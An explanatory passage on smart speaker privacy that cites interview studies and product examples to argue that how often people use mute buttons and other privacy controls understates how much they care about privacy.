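People's behaviour often seems not to match their stated concern about privacy. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart speaker users, who also kept diaries, and 17 non-users for *Alexa, Are You Listening?* The users rarely pressed the mute button or looked at their recording logs, and some were resigned to losing privacy. Many of the non-users saw no point in having a speaker or did not trust the companies. The interviews took place before the public learned in 2019 that company staff were listening to clips,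 and a sample of 34 is too small to show how common these attitudes and habits are. But Amazon also said that few Echo owners had turned on the option to keep voice recordings off its servers, which it has since withdrawn.

Some people unplug their smart speakers because they don't believe the mute button works. One participant who tried Candid Mic sometimes unplugged a Google speaker at a relative's home for this reason. Unplugging a speaker is far more trouble than pressing a button, so people who do it clearly care about privacy, but a company that only counted button presses would record them as unconcerned.

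Owners may also leave a control unused because they forget about it. Most people who cover their webcams by hand say they have forgotten to put the cover back on, according to Do and colleagues, even though they went to the trouble of getting one. Other owners may leave a control alone because using it would mean losing a feature they want. An Echo owner who wants Alexa to recognise each member of the family, for example, can't also refuse to save recordings.

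Usage figures also leave out people who avoid these products, such as the ten people Do and colleagues interviewed before designing their microphone. This group may include those who feel most strongly about always-listening features.

There is much less evidence about people who buy a listening device and then give it up. The smart-home study measured only whether owners were inclined to continue, which may not predict what they do months later. It is too early to know for Siri Recap, because developers got the first test version only in November 2026. The most informative data would be the share of people who still have it on three months after turning it on, and the reasons the others stopped. Apple's statistics would not show whether someone quit because the summaries were useless or because a partner objected.
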